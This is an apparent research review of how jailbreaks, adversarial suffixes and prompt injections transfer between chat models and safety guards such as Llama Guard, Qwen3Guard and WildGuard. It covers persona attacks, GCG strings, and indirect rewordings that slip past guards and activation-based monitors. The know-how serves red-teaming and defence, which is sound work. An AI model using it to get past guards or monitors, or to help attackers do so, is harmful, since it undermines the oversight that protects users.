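Two models can have similar representations because they share a base, or for other reasons, such as training on the same public text. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) measured how similar representations are across 20 open-weight chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. The study later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*.

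To compare two models, Angell and colleagues gave each the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the hidden state of the last token about four-fifths of the way through the layers. For every prompt they listed its 100 nearest neighbours, the prompts with the closest hidden states. If G and G′ are the sets of neighbour links in the two models, then

similarity = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

The similarity is the number of links that both models have, divided by the number that at least one has. If the models agree on 60 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. Values above 0.5 were rare. The similarity is measured on harmless prompts so that it does not reflect any mechanism that reacts only to sensitive content.

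They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful queries, which gave 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten responses to each prompt from every model. A language model acting as judge scored each response from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. A jailbreak's strength is its average score over the ten responses, and it succeeds if any response scores at least 0.5. In their trials, weaker judges often counted responses that didn't refuse but contained nothing harmful as successes, which inflates measured transfer.

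They then measured how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on another (the target). They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that fails. An AUROC of 0.5 means the prediction is no better than chance. No highly similar pair of models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. Similar representations therefore went with predictable transfer but were not necessary for it, so guards and models may share failures regardless of family.

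The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Only six of the 20 models are that large, so this result is based on 15 distinct pairs, and in three of them both models are 70-billion-parameter Llama releases.

An AUROC also doesn't measure the transfer rate, since it can be high when very few prompts succeed on the target, provided those few were the strongest on the source. And the same prompts may be strong on both models because some jailbreak methods are better overall. The ICLR version reports that persona-based jailbreaks transferred far more often than cipher-based ones. Angell and colleagues infer that attacks in natural language exploit representations that many models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of one model. Capability could explain part of the difference, since a model that cannot decode a cipher cannot answer the hidden request, however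 similar its representations are to the source model's.

### Making two models more alike

Similarity and transfer might be correlated because of something else that related models share, such as size or safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore made pairs of models more similar and measured whether transfer rose. They used distillation, training a student model to imitate a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The student also trained on 5,120 refusals it had written before the distillation, to preserve its ability to refuse. The teacher received no harmful requests during this process.

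In all three experiments, the teacher and the student came from different families. Their similarity rose most when Qwen-2.5 14B learned from Gemma-2 27B, from 0.28 to 0.42. If the neighbour lists overlapped equally for every prompt, that would be an increase from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59. In the other two pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12.

Transfer from student to teacher increased after distillation in all three pairs. Angell and colleagues found this with the fixed set of jailbreaks, at every strength threshold they tried, and with adversarial suffixes they searched for on the student before and after distillation. For the two Qwen students, however, the suffixes' average score on the teacher stayed at about a quarter or below.

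Angell and colleagues conclude that the induced similarity causes the increase in transfer. The experiment supports a narrower causal claim. The teacher did not change, so its vulnerability to any given prompt stayed the same. Training the student on the teacher's harmless answers changed which prompts worked well on the student, and those prompts were now more likely to work on the teacher too. But distillation also changes a student's style, how readily it complies, and which jailbreaks work on it strongly enough to be counted. Any of these could have contributed to the increase, alongside the change in representation.

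A further reason for doubt is that similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, while the transfer scores followed a different curve. Angell and colleagues think the curves differ because they measured similarity at a single layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model. That is plausible, but it means that single-layer similarity cannot be the full cause. A stricter test would be to train a second student on harmless answers from an unrelated model and check whether that student's jailbreaks transfer to the original teacher any better than before.

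Distilling one Llama model into another had almost no effect on their similarity, perhaps because they already shared training data or one had been the other's teacher. Distilling across families made the models more similar. A developer who trains a guard from a different family on a policy model's outputs might therefore make the two more alike and lose some of the benefit of a different base. These experiments don't show that directly, because the students learned to answer as the teacher did, while a guard learns to label text.

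### Refusal directions and suffixes

Both studies concern the link between representations and transfer, and neither identifies which features a jailbreak changes. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, examined one candidate, the refusal direction. Andy Arditi and colleagues had found in 2024 that adding a certain vector to a chat model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, while subtracting it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones. The vector is the difference between two averages:

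v = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

Ball and colleagues studied suffixes found by GCG on four chat models: Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Vicuna-13B-v1.5 and Llama-2-7B-Chat. For the first two, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions. For the other two, they took one suffix per question from an existing archive. Three quantities correlated strongly with transfer. The first is how far the activation points along the refusal direction when the request has no suffix. The second, the push, is how far the suffix moves the activation back along that direction. The third, the orthogonal shift, is how far the suffix moves the activation at right angles to that direction.

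For example, suppose the refusal direction is a unit vector along the horizontal axis in two dimensions. A request whose activation is at (5, 1) has a value of 5 along that direction. If a suffix moves the activation to (2, 5), the push is 5 − 2 = 3 and the orthogonal shift is 5 − 1 = 4. Requests with a low initial value along the refusal direction were easier to jailbreak, and suffixes with a large push and a large orthogonal shift transferred more often. The least successful suffixes barely reduced the activation's alignment with the refusal direction.

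Similarity in meaning between two requests poorly predicted whether a suffix made for one would work on the other. On Vicuna and Llama 2, Ball and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity multiplied the odds of more transfer by 0.86 to 1.53, depending on the model and how they measured meaning.

These findings support the premise that attacks act on identifiable features, at least for suffixes. They do not show that a shared base increases transfer, because most of the analysis concerns transfer between requests on the same model, and the comparison between models pairs Llama 3.2 with Qwen. Suffixes made on Llama worked better on Qwen than suffixes made on Qwen did on Llama, which Ball and colleagues connect with Llama's stronger safety training. The neighbour measure in the distillation experiments has the same value in both directions, so similarity alone cannot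 explain this asymmetry. Each model's resistance must also matter, and a guard may be more resistant to a suffix than the policy model on which the attacker found it.

### Answering and classifying

The main objection to the inheritance argument is that all these experiments measure transfer between models that answer questions. A jailbreak counts as successful if the target model gives a harmful answer, so the experiments don't show whether it would make a guard output the label "safe". They also don't test the premise that a guard's verdict depends on the features that the jailbreak changes.

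GCG favours strings that make the model more likely to open its answer agreeably, and it does not reward them for making the request look harmless. A suffix could therefore stop the policy model from refusing without removing the features that mark the request as one for a bomb, and a guard with the same base could still read those features correctly. The suffix result of Alotaibi and Ahmed fits this possibility, though their guard and Vicuna did not share a checkpoint.

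Despite its name, the refusal direction may matter to a guard, which has no need to decline requests. The direction is defined by contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones. Ball and colleagues describe it as capturing the model's internal representation of harmfulness, and a guard needs such a representation. If a suffix makes the model represent a request as less harmful, a guard that relies on the same direction should be more likely to miss it. If the suffix only weakens the link between recognising harm and refusing, the guard should be unaffected.

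Which of these happens may depend on whether the guard was trained from a chat model or from a pretrained checkpoint. Training a chat model to be a guard may turn its existing refusal mechanism into a classifier. A guard trained from a pretrained checkpoint has had no refusal training, so it relies on features learned in pretraining and on whatever its own labelled examples teach it. If so, guards trained from chat models are more likely to inherit a jailbreak.

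Tan and colleagues cite two older studies that concern classifiers. Yinghua Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that images altered to fool a pretrained vision model fooled its fine-tuned versions more often than images made on other models did. In *LinkPrompt* (2024), Yue Xu and Wenjie Wang crafted adversarial prompts on pretrained encoder models, which process text without writing replies, and found that the prompts transferred to versions fine-tuned for classification. These studies are the closest precedents for a guard that inherits a weakness, and they make the untested premise more credible. However, their attacks were designed to disrupt classification from the start, whereas a jailbreak is designed to get an answer, and any effect on a classifier is incidental.

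Angell and colleagues recommend external classifiers as a defence, arguing that safeguards trained into a model's own weights are open to attacks developed on a distilled copy. A separate guard avoids that problem only if the jailbreak does not also disturb the features that the guard's verdict depends on.

An evaluator could test this argument by adapting the measurements that Ball and colleagues made on chat models. The evaluator would take a guard fine-tuned from the attacked checkpoint, compute the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts inside the guard's own template, and measure how far each successful jailbreak shifts the guard's activations along that direction. Repeating this with a guard from another base would show whether the shared checkpoint adds to the shift. If jailbreaks shifted the policy model's activations a long way but hardly shifted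 those of the same-family guard, the argument's last premise would fail, even if the two models still shared most of their features.

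## The case that transfer is unreliable even within a family

An adversarial suffix may depend on quirks of the weights it was optimized on, and a guard fine-tuned from the same base has different weights. According to *SALSA* (2026), GCG suffixes tend to overfit to patterns of their source model, which limits their transfer.

The guard's template also surrounds the string with text that was not present during the search, and the tokenizer may split the same characters differently when the neighbouring text changes. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) had to discard candidate strings whose tokens changed after conversion to text and back.

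The guard's output also differs, since GCG selects strings that elicit an agreeable opening, not the word "safe". To defeat a guard, a string made on the policy model must therefore still work with different weights, a different template and a different output, even if both models have the same base.

### Universal strings on thirteen open models

Andy Zou and colleagues introduced GCG in 2023 and reported that universal strings made on a few open models also jailbroke commercial ones. Many researchers came to regard such strings as highly transferable. Meade, Patel and Reddy tested that belief on 13 open chat models in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025). For each source model or group of source models, they used GCG to make three 20-token strings on 25 varied harmful requests, running each search for up to 24 hours. They measured how much a string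 raised the attack success rate above that of the plain request, so a model that already answered plain requests did not count as jailbroken.

Six of the 13 models (two Llama 2 chat, two Gemma and two Starling) had gone through preference optimization for safety, which moves a model towards the responses that raters prefer. On average, strings made on the groups of Vicuna and Guanaco models that Zou and colleagues had used barely raised attack success on any of the six. Some of the strings did work on MPT-7B-Chat, Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B, which had no such training. Meade and colleagues also repeated part of the original experiment with its looser measure of success and got similar results on the shared models, so they attribute their different conclusion to their wider choice of targets.

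Strings made on Llama-2-7B-Chat did not reliably work on Llama-2-13B-Chat, or vice versa. This is the study's best-known evidence against transfer within a family, but the strings made on the 13B model barely worked even on that model. They raised its attack success by only 4 percentage points on average, and two of the three got no harmful answer from it. Meta also pretrained each size separately, so the two models do not share a checkpoint. The result agrees with that of Tan and colleagues, whose strings transferred to fine-tunes of the 7B chat model but almost never to fine-tunes of the 13B one.

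Another comparison in the study is more relevant to guards. Meade and colleagues used supervised training on examples of safe behaviour to fine-tune three versions of the pretrained Llama 2 7B model, one of which imitated the answers of Llama-2-7B-Chat. All three refused plain harmful requests nearly as well as the preference-trained models. Yet 100 steps of GCG search raised attack success by at least 40 points on each of them, but did not raise it on Llama-2-7B-Chat. All four models come from the same pretrained checkpoint, so their later training must account for the difference. Preference optimization may not be the whole explanation, because a 1.3-billion-parameter model that Meade and colleagues trained with it was jailbroken as quickly as its supervised counterpart.

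That finding weakens the idea that a shared base means shared weaknesses. But developers usually make guards with supervised fine-tuning, and strings from other models transferred more often to the chat models trained for safety this way. If classifiers behave similarly, a guard could be an easier target than the chat model it protects. Meade and colleagues did not test guards as targets.

They also do not claim that no strings transfer. They call transfer inconsistent if a string fails on most other models. That standard is sensible for a scientific claim about transfer but poor for an operator, because an attacker can make many strings, discard those that fail, and keep the one that works.

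### Transfer among newer models

The 13 models date from 2023 and early 2024. Hofer and colleagues tested transfer between newer models, though for prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in text that an AI agent reads while working, such as an email, and the agent carries it out. The researchers made strings on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models, using only tasks where the strings had worked on Qwen3-4B. This selection avoids the problem with the Llama 2 13B strings. The table gives success rates in percent.

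| Target | Strings made for one task | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2 | under 2 |

On the larger Qwen models, the strings kept between 35% and 76% of their success on the source model, even though the largest target has almost sixty times as many parameters. This is far more within-family transfer than Meade and colleagues found. Some of it may come from the attacker's instruction, which every injection also contains in plain words. On Qwen3-4B, the instruction alone worked about 25% of the time in one of the four task domains and 20% in another, but almost never in the other two.

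The steep fall in success when strings made on Qwen were used outside the Qwen family may reflect GPT-5's general resistance to attack rather than its different family. Even the readable attacks that Hofer and colleagues tuned directly against GPT-5 succeeded at most 4.7% of the time. The experiment would have needed an easily attacked target from another developer to separate the two explanations.

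Jailbreak suffixes sometimes transfer between model families. In *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025), a set of six suffixes found on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models succeeded on 92.7% of harmful requests to a Mistral model, compared with 51.7% for a simple baseline. Suffixes can also be unpredictable on a single model, where Ball and colleagues found some that failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

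### An adapter that stopped transfer completely

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme failure within a family in *TrapSuffix*. They added a small LoRA adapter to each of three chat models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B. Suffixes made on the unmodified models had high success rates on those models, but the rate fell to zero when the adapter was added. The adapters took up about 16 megabytes, a tiny fraction of the models' size.

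Du and colleagues trained these adapters as a defence against this kind of attack. The training draws a suffix search towards a set of rare tokens chosen in advance, and makes harmful answers less likely when those tokens appear. They trained on harmful questions from JailbreakBench and then tested the defence on the same benchmark. Guard training is not designed to defend against suffix attacks. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, many suffixes still worked after fine-tuning on ordinary data. The zero in *TrapSuffix* shows that a small change in weights can stop transfer if a developer trains for it, but it is weak evidence of what ordinary fine-tuning does.

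If a suffix contains one of the chosen tokens, Du and colleagues count the attack as blocked because the defender can trace it, even when the model gives a harmful answer. When the attack used in the transfer experiment was aimed directly at the adapted models, it produced 91 harmful answers, all of which counted as blocked. This undermines their claim that suffixes made on the adapted models also fail against those models. It probably does not explain why no suffixes from the unmodified models succeeded, since Du and colleagues classify those suffixes as untraceable.

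Their comparison of defences includes real guards. For two attacks that produce mostly gibberish, the rates with and without Llama Guard checking the prompt can be averaged:

| Policy model | Without a guard | With Llama Guard | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 24.5% | 8.5% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.5% | 2.5% | 38% |
| Vicuna-13B | 67.5% | 21.0% | 31% |

The remaining share is about the same for Llama-3-8B, Vicuna and Qwen. If Llama ancestry helped these strings get past Llama Guard, the share should be clearly larger for Llama-3-8B and for Vicuna, which also descends from a Llama model. However, the Llama-3-8B figure rests on only 13 successes in 200 attempts without the guard, and the results table does not give the guard's version, so it is unclear how closely the guard is related to either model. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard did much better, blocking 98% of requests with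 a suffix, but it was tested against only one string.

### Attacks replayed across four generations of Gemma

A guard and its policy model may come from different generations of a family. *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* (Mitra, 2026) tested transfer across four generations of Google's Gemma chat models, with 7 to 31 billion parameters. Each attack combined a strategy, such as role-play or a claim of authority, with an optional encoding of the text, rather than using an optimized string. An evolutionary program kept the best attack for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm, and Mitra then replayed each model's collection on the other three.

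Attacks evolved on other generations succeeded 49% to 52% of the time on Gemma 1, 44% to 46% on Gemma 3, and only 14% to 18% on Gemma 4. Their success depended almost entirely on the target, not on the generation they came from. On Gemma 3, attacks from Gemma 1, 2 and 4 succeeded 45.5%, 44.5% and 45.5% of the time, so the neighbouring generations had no advantage over the more distant one. A newer base is not always more resistant. Gemma 3 was the weakest of the four against attacks evolved on itself, at 68.7%, compared with 45.5% for the older Gemma 2 and 33.9% for Gemma 4.

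These rates are poor evidence of transfer because plain requests did about as well. Mitra found that evolution added only 7 to 14 percentage points to the success of unaltered benchmark requests. By subtraction, plain requests must have succeeded on Gemma 3 roughly 55% to 62% of the time, more often than the transferred attacks. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different mixes of requests, but many of the apparent transfers may be requests that Gemma 3 would have answered anyway. The grader was also weak, since in a check of 52 responses its verdicts on harm matched a larger model's only slightly more often than they would by chance.

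### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that whether an attack transfers depends on what it changes. In their account, attacks that change the input, such as the words of a prompt, can transfer because models trained on similar data learn to respond to inputs in similar ways. Attacks that directly change a model's internal representation generally do not transfer, because each model arranges its representation differently.

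They prove this for a simple case. Let a network compute f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of the input x and w is a list of output weights. A second network has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the output weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any change to x affects them equally. But suppose an attacker adds a vector δ to the representation:

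- in the first network, the output changes by w · δ;
- in the second network, it changes by w · (Qδ).

These two effects are equal only if the two representations align in the direction that matters for the output. If Q is a random rotation and δ is the most damaging vector of its length for the first network, the effect of δ on the second network is a random fraction of its effect on the first. That fraction has mean 0 and variance 1/H, where H is the number of values in the representation. For a representation of 4,096 values, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 1.6%, and the change is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

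Language models behaved much as this predicts. Gupta and colleagues attacked them with soft prompts, lists of numbers inserted where the representations of words would normally go. Soft prompts made on one model hardly ever worked on independently developed models, though the searches for them gave unstable results. But they transferred consistently among 13 closely related models, often working as well as on the model they were made for. These were one 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and checkpoints from fine-tuning it on three datasets.

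The fine-tunes met the condition for transfer because their representations were still aligned. The average cosine similarity between two models' representations of the same text, which is 1 when they point the same way, was above 0.9 for every pair of fine-tunes and below 0.05 for independently developed models. A second measure, which ignores rotations, was as high as 0.99 even for some independent pairs, so two models can organise texts in nearly the same way without using the same coordinates. The neighbour lists of Angell and colleagues can indicate that two models are likely to share text jailbreaks, but they also ignore rotations, so they can't indicate that a soft prompt would transfer.

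For guards, this argument gives the sceptics only limited support. An ordinary user can attack only through text input, so the obstacle to representation attacks does not protect a guard from a jailbreak prompt. That obstacle may also disappear when the guard and its policy model are fine-tuned from the same checkpoint. The proof does not favour the inheritance view either. Input attacks transfer perfectly in the proof because the two networks compute the same function, but a policy model and a guard compute different functions, since one writes answers and the other writes labels.

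Text attacks also transferred unevenly. Gupta and colleagues made suffixes using pairs of models that accept both text and images, then tested them on 14 others. A single suffix could succeed on anywhere from 0% to 100% of requests, depending on the target. There was some sign that transfer was stronger between models with the same underlying language model.

### The reply from rewordings

Someone who holds the inheritance view can accept that adversarial strings transfer poorly and still expect rewordings to transfer, because any competent model can understand them. Angell and colleagues found that persona-based jailbreaks transferred far more often than ciphers, which supports this expectation for chat models.

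Some evidence from guards supports this as well. Two of the attacks that Du and colleagues tested produced text natural enough that a filter for improbable text never stopped them. When Llama Guard checked the prompt, these attacks kept 54% of their success across the three policy models, compared with 32% for the two gibberish attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard likewise performed worst on prompts that a language model had reworded.

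But readable prompts do not always transfer either, as models may understand the same meaning and still respond to it differently. Meade and colleagues also tested a genetic search that produces fluent prompts. Prompts made on Vicuna transferred as inconsistently as the gibberish did, with especially poor results on the preference-trained models. Hofer and colleagues found that injections posing as orders from an administrator often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first attempt but largely failed on GPT-5. The injections that worked on GPT-5 fitted in with the user's task.

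The appeal to meaning also creates a problem for the reply. A reworded request can produce a harmful answer only if the policy model can work out what the user wants. A guard that understands the request equally well has the information it needs to flag it. In Du and colleagues' tests, both natural-sounding attacks succeeded 4% of the time or less on every policy model when WildGuard checked the prompt. A rewording should therefore get past a guard mainly when the guard relies more on how a request sounds than on what it asks for, and a guard built on any base can have that fault.

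## The case that guards and models share failures whatever their family

Models trained separately on similar examples can learn to recognise harm by the same cues. One such cue is explicitness, which Karne defines as how directly a prompt's wording states its aim. A blunt version of the bank-email request names the theft of passwords, a direct version asks for an email that impersonates the bank, and an indirect version leaves the reader to infer the purpose.

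Benchmarks contain few indirect requests. Of the 647 harmful requests Karne drew from three public collections, 335 were blunt, 298 direct and only 14 indirect. If training data has a similar mix, a policy model can learn to refuse, and a guard to flag, mostly by responding to plain statements of harm. Both would then fail when the harm is implied, even if different developers pretrained them.

Models from different developers also make similar errors on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, which may reflect overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning or a common architecture. But part of that correlation arises because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Even three cautious forecasters with nothing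 else in common would have correlated errors.

Jailbreaks provide closer evidence. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) found that requests that were hard to jailbreak on one model tended to be hard on others. Rank correlations were typically between 0.6 and 0.8, or 0.3 to 0.5 where one of the models had the circuit-breaking defence. But the study compared policy models, so it does not show whether the same requests are hard to jailbreak on guards.

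### One request in three wordings

Karne's study tested a policy model and several guards on the same 647 requests, each in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. The original wording served as whichever version matched its explicitness, and a language model wrote the other two. Two models, one of which wrote most of the new versions, had to agree that the intent was unchanged and that each version was clearly blunter than the last. Two people then checked 100 of these sets. They judged the intent unchanged in 97% and 100% of sets, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. They often disagreed with the intended order of the direct and blunt versions, so the contrast between indirect wording and the other two is more reliable than the one between direct and blunt.

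The policy model was Gemma-4-31B-IT. Karne sampled eight responses to every prompt and counted a request as answered if at least one response complied. Of the 647 requests, Gemma answered 12 when the wording was blunt, 71 when it was direct and 340 when it was indirect.

Karne graded each of Gemma's answers to the softened requests against the original request, because softening the wording might also have made the request milder. Gemma refused 344 requests in all eight attempts when they were worded bluntly but answered a softer version of each. For 297 of these, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful. Two annotators read about 200 of the answers and rated nearly all of them harmful.

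### Four guards from outside the Gemma family

Karne tested four text guards: Llama Guard 3 8B, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard. Their bases come from Meta, Qwen, Mistral AI and OpenAI, so none shares a base with Gemma. Each guard received only the prompt. Karne set each threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 benign chat prompts and kept it fixed for all three wordings. The table gives the percentage of requests flagged, except in the last two columns.

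| Guard | All, blunt | All, direct | All, indirect | Refused, indirect | Answered, indirect | Ratio of refused to answered | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94 | 77 | 15 | 26 | 4 | 6.4 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 99 | 89 | 40 | 55 | 26 | 2.1 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 99 | 88 | 54 | 63 | 47 | 1.4 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76 | 74 | 59 | 63 | 55 | 1.1 | 153 |

Every guard flagged a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused than of those it answered. The last column shows misses among the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when softened. The best guard missed 44% of these, and Llama Guard 3 missed 93%. Since none of the guards comes from the Gemma family, a shared base cannot explain the gap. Karne also found the gap, to varying degrees, with Qwen3-32B as the policy model.

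Guards differ greatly in how much more often they catch refused requests than answered ones. For gpt-oss-safeguard on indirect wording, the 95% interval for the ratio is 1.0 to 1.3, so there may be hardly any gap, though the ratio rises to 2.0 on direct wording. This guard's scores bunch so closely near their maximum that 17% to 25% of its verdicts changed from run to run, and Karne used the majority verdict of three runs. A more lenient threshold, at which the guards flagged 10% of benign prompts, reduced the gap, but they still caught refused indirect requests 1.7 times as often as answered ones, on average.

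The requests that Gemma refused may simply have been more severe than those it answered, so Karne divided the requests into eight categories of harm, such as fraud and violence. The ratio for the four guards pooled stayed above one in every category, ranging from 1.13 to 1.88. Severity can still vary within a category. Comparing different wordings of the same request gives stronger evidence because it holds the request constant, much as Alotaibi and Ahmed held difficulty constant. As the wording softened, Gemma answered more requests and all four guards flagged fewer.

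### Whether implied harm is too ambiguous to flag

In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) tested whether guards miss harm that a careful reader can see, using instructions for a simulated kitchen robot. They attached harmful reasons to five ordinary tasks, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick, and varied how openly they stated the reason. Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard flagged 92% to 98% of the 51 blunt versions but only 0% to 6% of the versions that implied the harm. Human annotators recognised the harm in 82% of the implied versions and marked 10% of harmless controls as harmful.

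So ambiguity can explain only a small part of the guards' misses on these instructions. The study is a follow-up by the same lead author with much the same method, so it is not an independent replication. Because the robot models it tested cannot refuse, it measures the guards' failures but not whether a policy model shares them. *GLiGuard* (2026) also lists indirect phrasing without explicit harm words among the misses of its own guard, but it gives examples rather than a rate.

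### How much the failures overlap

Softer wording makes co-failure more likely because it raises both models' failure rates on the same inputs. Karne's percentages let us estimate the combined effect. Across all three wordings, Gemma answered about 22% of the 1,941 prompts and WildGuard missed about 20%, so independent failures would coincide on about 4%. They actually coincided on about 10%, a correlation of roughly 0.37, compared with only 0.16 within the indirect wording alone. For Llama Guard 3, the correlation rises from about 0.3 to 0.56 when all three wordings are included.

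Much of the correlation between a guard and Gemma therefore comes from their shared response to wording. The exact values depend on the mix of prompts, and Karne used equal numbers of each wording, which would not be the case in real traffic.

Karne also measured how often pairs of monitors missed the same requests. Besides the four text guards, he tested three monitors that read Gemma's activations: two probes and Latent Guard, which scores a prompt by comparing its activations with those of known harmful and harmless prompts. For each of the 21 possible pairs, he set the thresholds so that the two monitors together flagged at most 1% of benign prompts, then counted how many of the 344 softened requests both missed.

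Fifteen of the 21 pairs had more shared misses than they would have if their misses were independent. The largest excess was 23 requests, for WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, which both missed 203 when 180 were expected. Two of the six pairs of text guards had almost exactly the expected number.

These excesses are small, but the comparison leaves out most of the effect of wording. All 344 requests are worded softly enough for Gemma to answer, so their wording varies much less than it does across the whole set. The high joint miss rates come mainly from each monitor's weakness on such wording. An operator gains little from combining monitors, because at the same rate of false alarms, no pair that flagged a request when either monitor did missed fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard alone.

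The three monitors inside Gemma read the policy model's own activations, but they still caught refused indirect requests about three times as often as answered ones. Among the text guards, only Llama Guard 3 had a gap at least as wide.

### Harm readings in the policy model and the guard

If explicitness is a shared cue, softening a request should lower the signs of harm inside both models. Karne measured those signs with a method from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), which identified one direction in a model's activations for harm and another for refusal. The harm reading is how far the activation at the request's last token lies along the harm direction. Karne expressed each model's reading in standard deviations of that model's readings for benign prompts.

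Gemma's harm reading of the 344 requests fell by an average of 3.8 standard deviations between the blunt version and the softened version that Gemma answered. Qwen3Guard's reading fell by 2.1 for the same change, and Llama Guard 3's readings also fell as the wording softened. The units differ between models, so the sizes of the drops are not directly comparable, but the readings fell in models from three developers.

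Karne notes that jailbreak wrappers in earlier work suppressed refusal but often left the harm reading high. Softer wording lowers the harm reading, so it can mislead a guard as well as the policy model.

Karne then changed Qwen3Guard's activations without changing the text. He used half the requests to calculate the average shift from indirect to blunt wording, and added some fraction of it to the activations for the other half:

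h′ = h + α · s · e

Here h is the guard's activation, e is a unit vector in the direction of the average shift, s is the shift's average length, and α sets how much of the shift to add. At α = 1, the activation for an indirect request moves as far as it would, on average, if the request were reworded bluntly. The table shows the percentage of answered indirect requests that the guard then flagged.

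| α | Shift from harmful requests | Same shift, harm direction removed | Shift from harmless prompts | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 0.2 | 57 | 40 | 47 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 57 | 70 | 28 |
| 1 | 100 | 85 | 96 | 26 |

The most striking result, in the fourth column, comes from a shift that Karne calculated only from harmless prompts, rewritten at the same three levels of explicitness. Adding this shift made the guard flag nearly every request, while a random shift of the same size had no such effect. The guard's verdict therefore depends on something that changes with bluntness in general.

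This experiment supports a causal link between explicitness and the verdict, but only in one guard. Karne applied the shift to harmful requests. Applying it to harmless ones would show whether it makes any text look unsafe or only exposes harm that the guard has partly detected. Removing a single harm direction may also leave information about harm elsewhere in the activations.

### A test of the cue on fifteen models

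*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) provides more independent evidence. It examines whether a model's harm reading is specific to that model or much the same across 15 chat models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and Ai2.

Their test uses requests on which two models disagree. For models A and B, take the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let π(A) be the probability that A's harm reading is higher for a randomly chosen prompt that A refused than for one that A answered, and define π(B) likewise. Then

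Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

Suppose both models give every prompt the same reading, and that reading ranks the prompts A refused above those A answered 70% of the time. B refused exactly the prompts that A answered, so the same reading ranks B's refusals higher only 30% of the time. The two rates sum to 1 and Π is 0. If each model's reading followed that model's own decisions instead, Π would be well above 0.

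The median Π for Latent Guard's reading was 0.04 at the end of the user's request, so the reading there was largely shared across models. It rose to 0.23 at the last token before the reply, and a direct measure of the model's tendency to refuse scored 0.45. Mishra and colleagues conclude that Karne's explanation fits the earlier position, while a monitor at the later position shares the model's blind spots because it reads the model's decision. A separate guard that receives only the prompt cannot read that decision, so the shared response to the request is what matters for it.

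Guards and models may interpret prompts similarly largely because they rely on vocabulary. On 2,248 reworded prompts, a simple classifier based on the frequency of words and word pairs distinguished harmful from harmless prompts better than Latent Guard trained on the same examples, with a median AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.65. If word frequencies are that informative, models don't need to share a base to learn to use them.

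Mishra and colleagues also found that Llama Guard 3 flagged refused harmful prompts 4.2 times as often as answered ones. Only two of the 15 policy models were Llama models. The finding agrees with Karne's result, but "answered" means less here because Mishra and colleagues counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as an answer. An audit of 135 such replies to harmful prompts found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial, sanitised or differently worded refusals. The 4.2 ratio is therefore better evidence that the guard and the models agree on obvious harm than that they fail together on dangerous requests.

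### Retraining Qwen3Guard on rewordings

If the weakness came from the base model's fixed representations, a small amount of further training should not easily remove it. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard with LoRA on 450 of the requests and kept 197 for testing. Gemma had answered 105 of the test requests in indirect wording. He reset each version's threshold so that it flagged 1% of benign chat prompts. The table gives percentages averaged over three training runs.

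| Version of Qwen3Guard | Answered indirect requests flagged | False alarms, indirect harmless prompts | False alarms, harmless prompts with harm words | Harmful prompts flagged, 24 other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 24 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 44 |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 46 |
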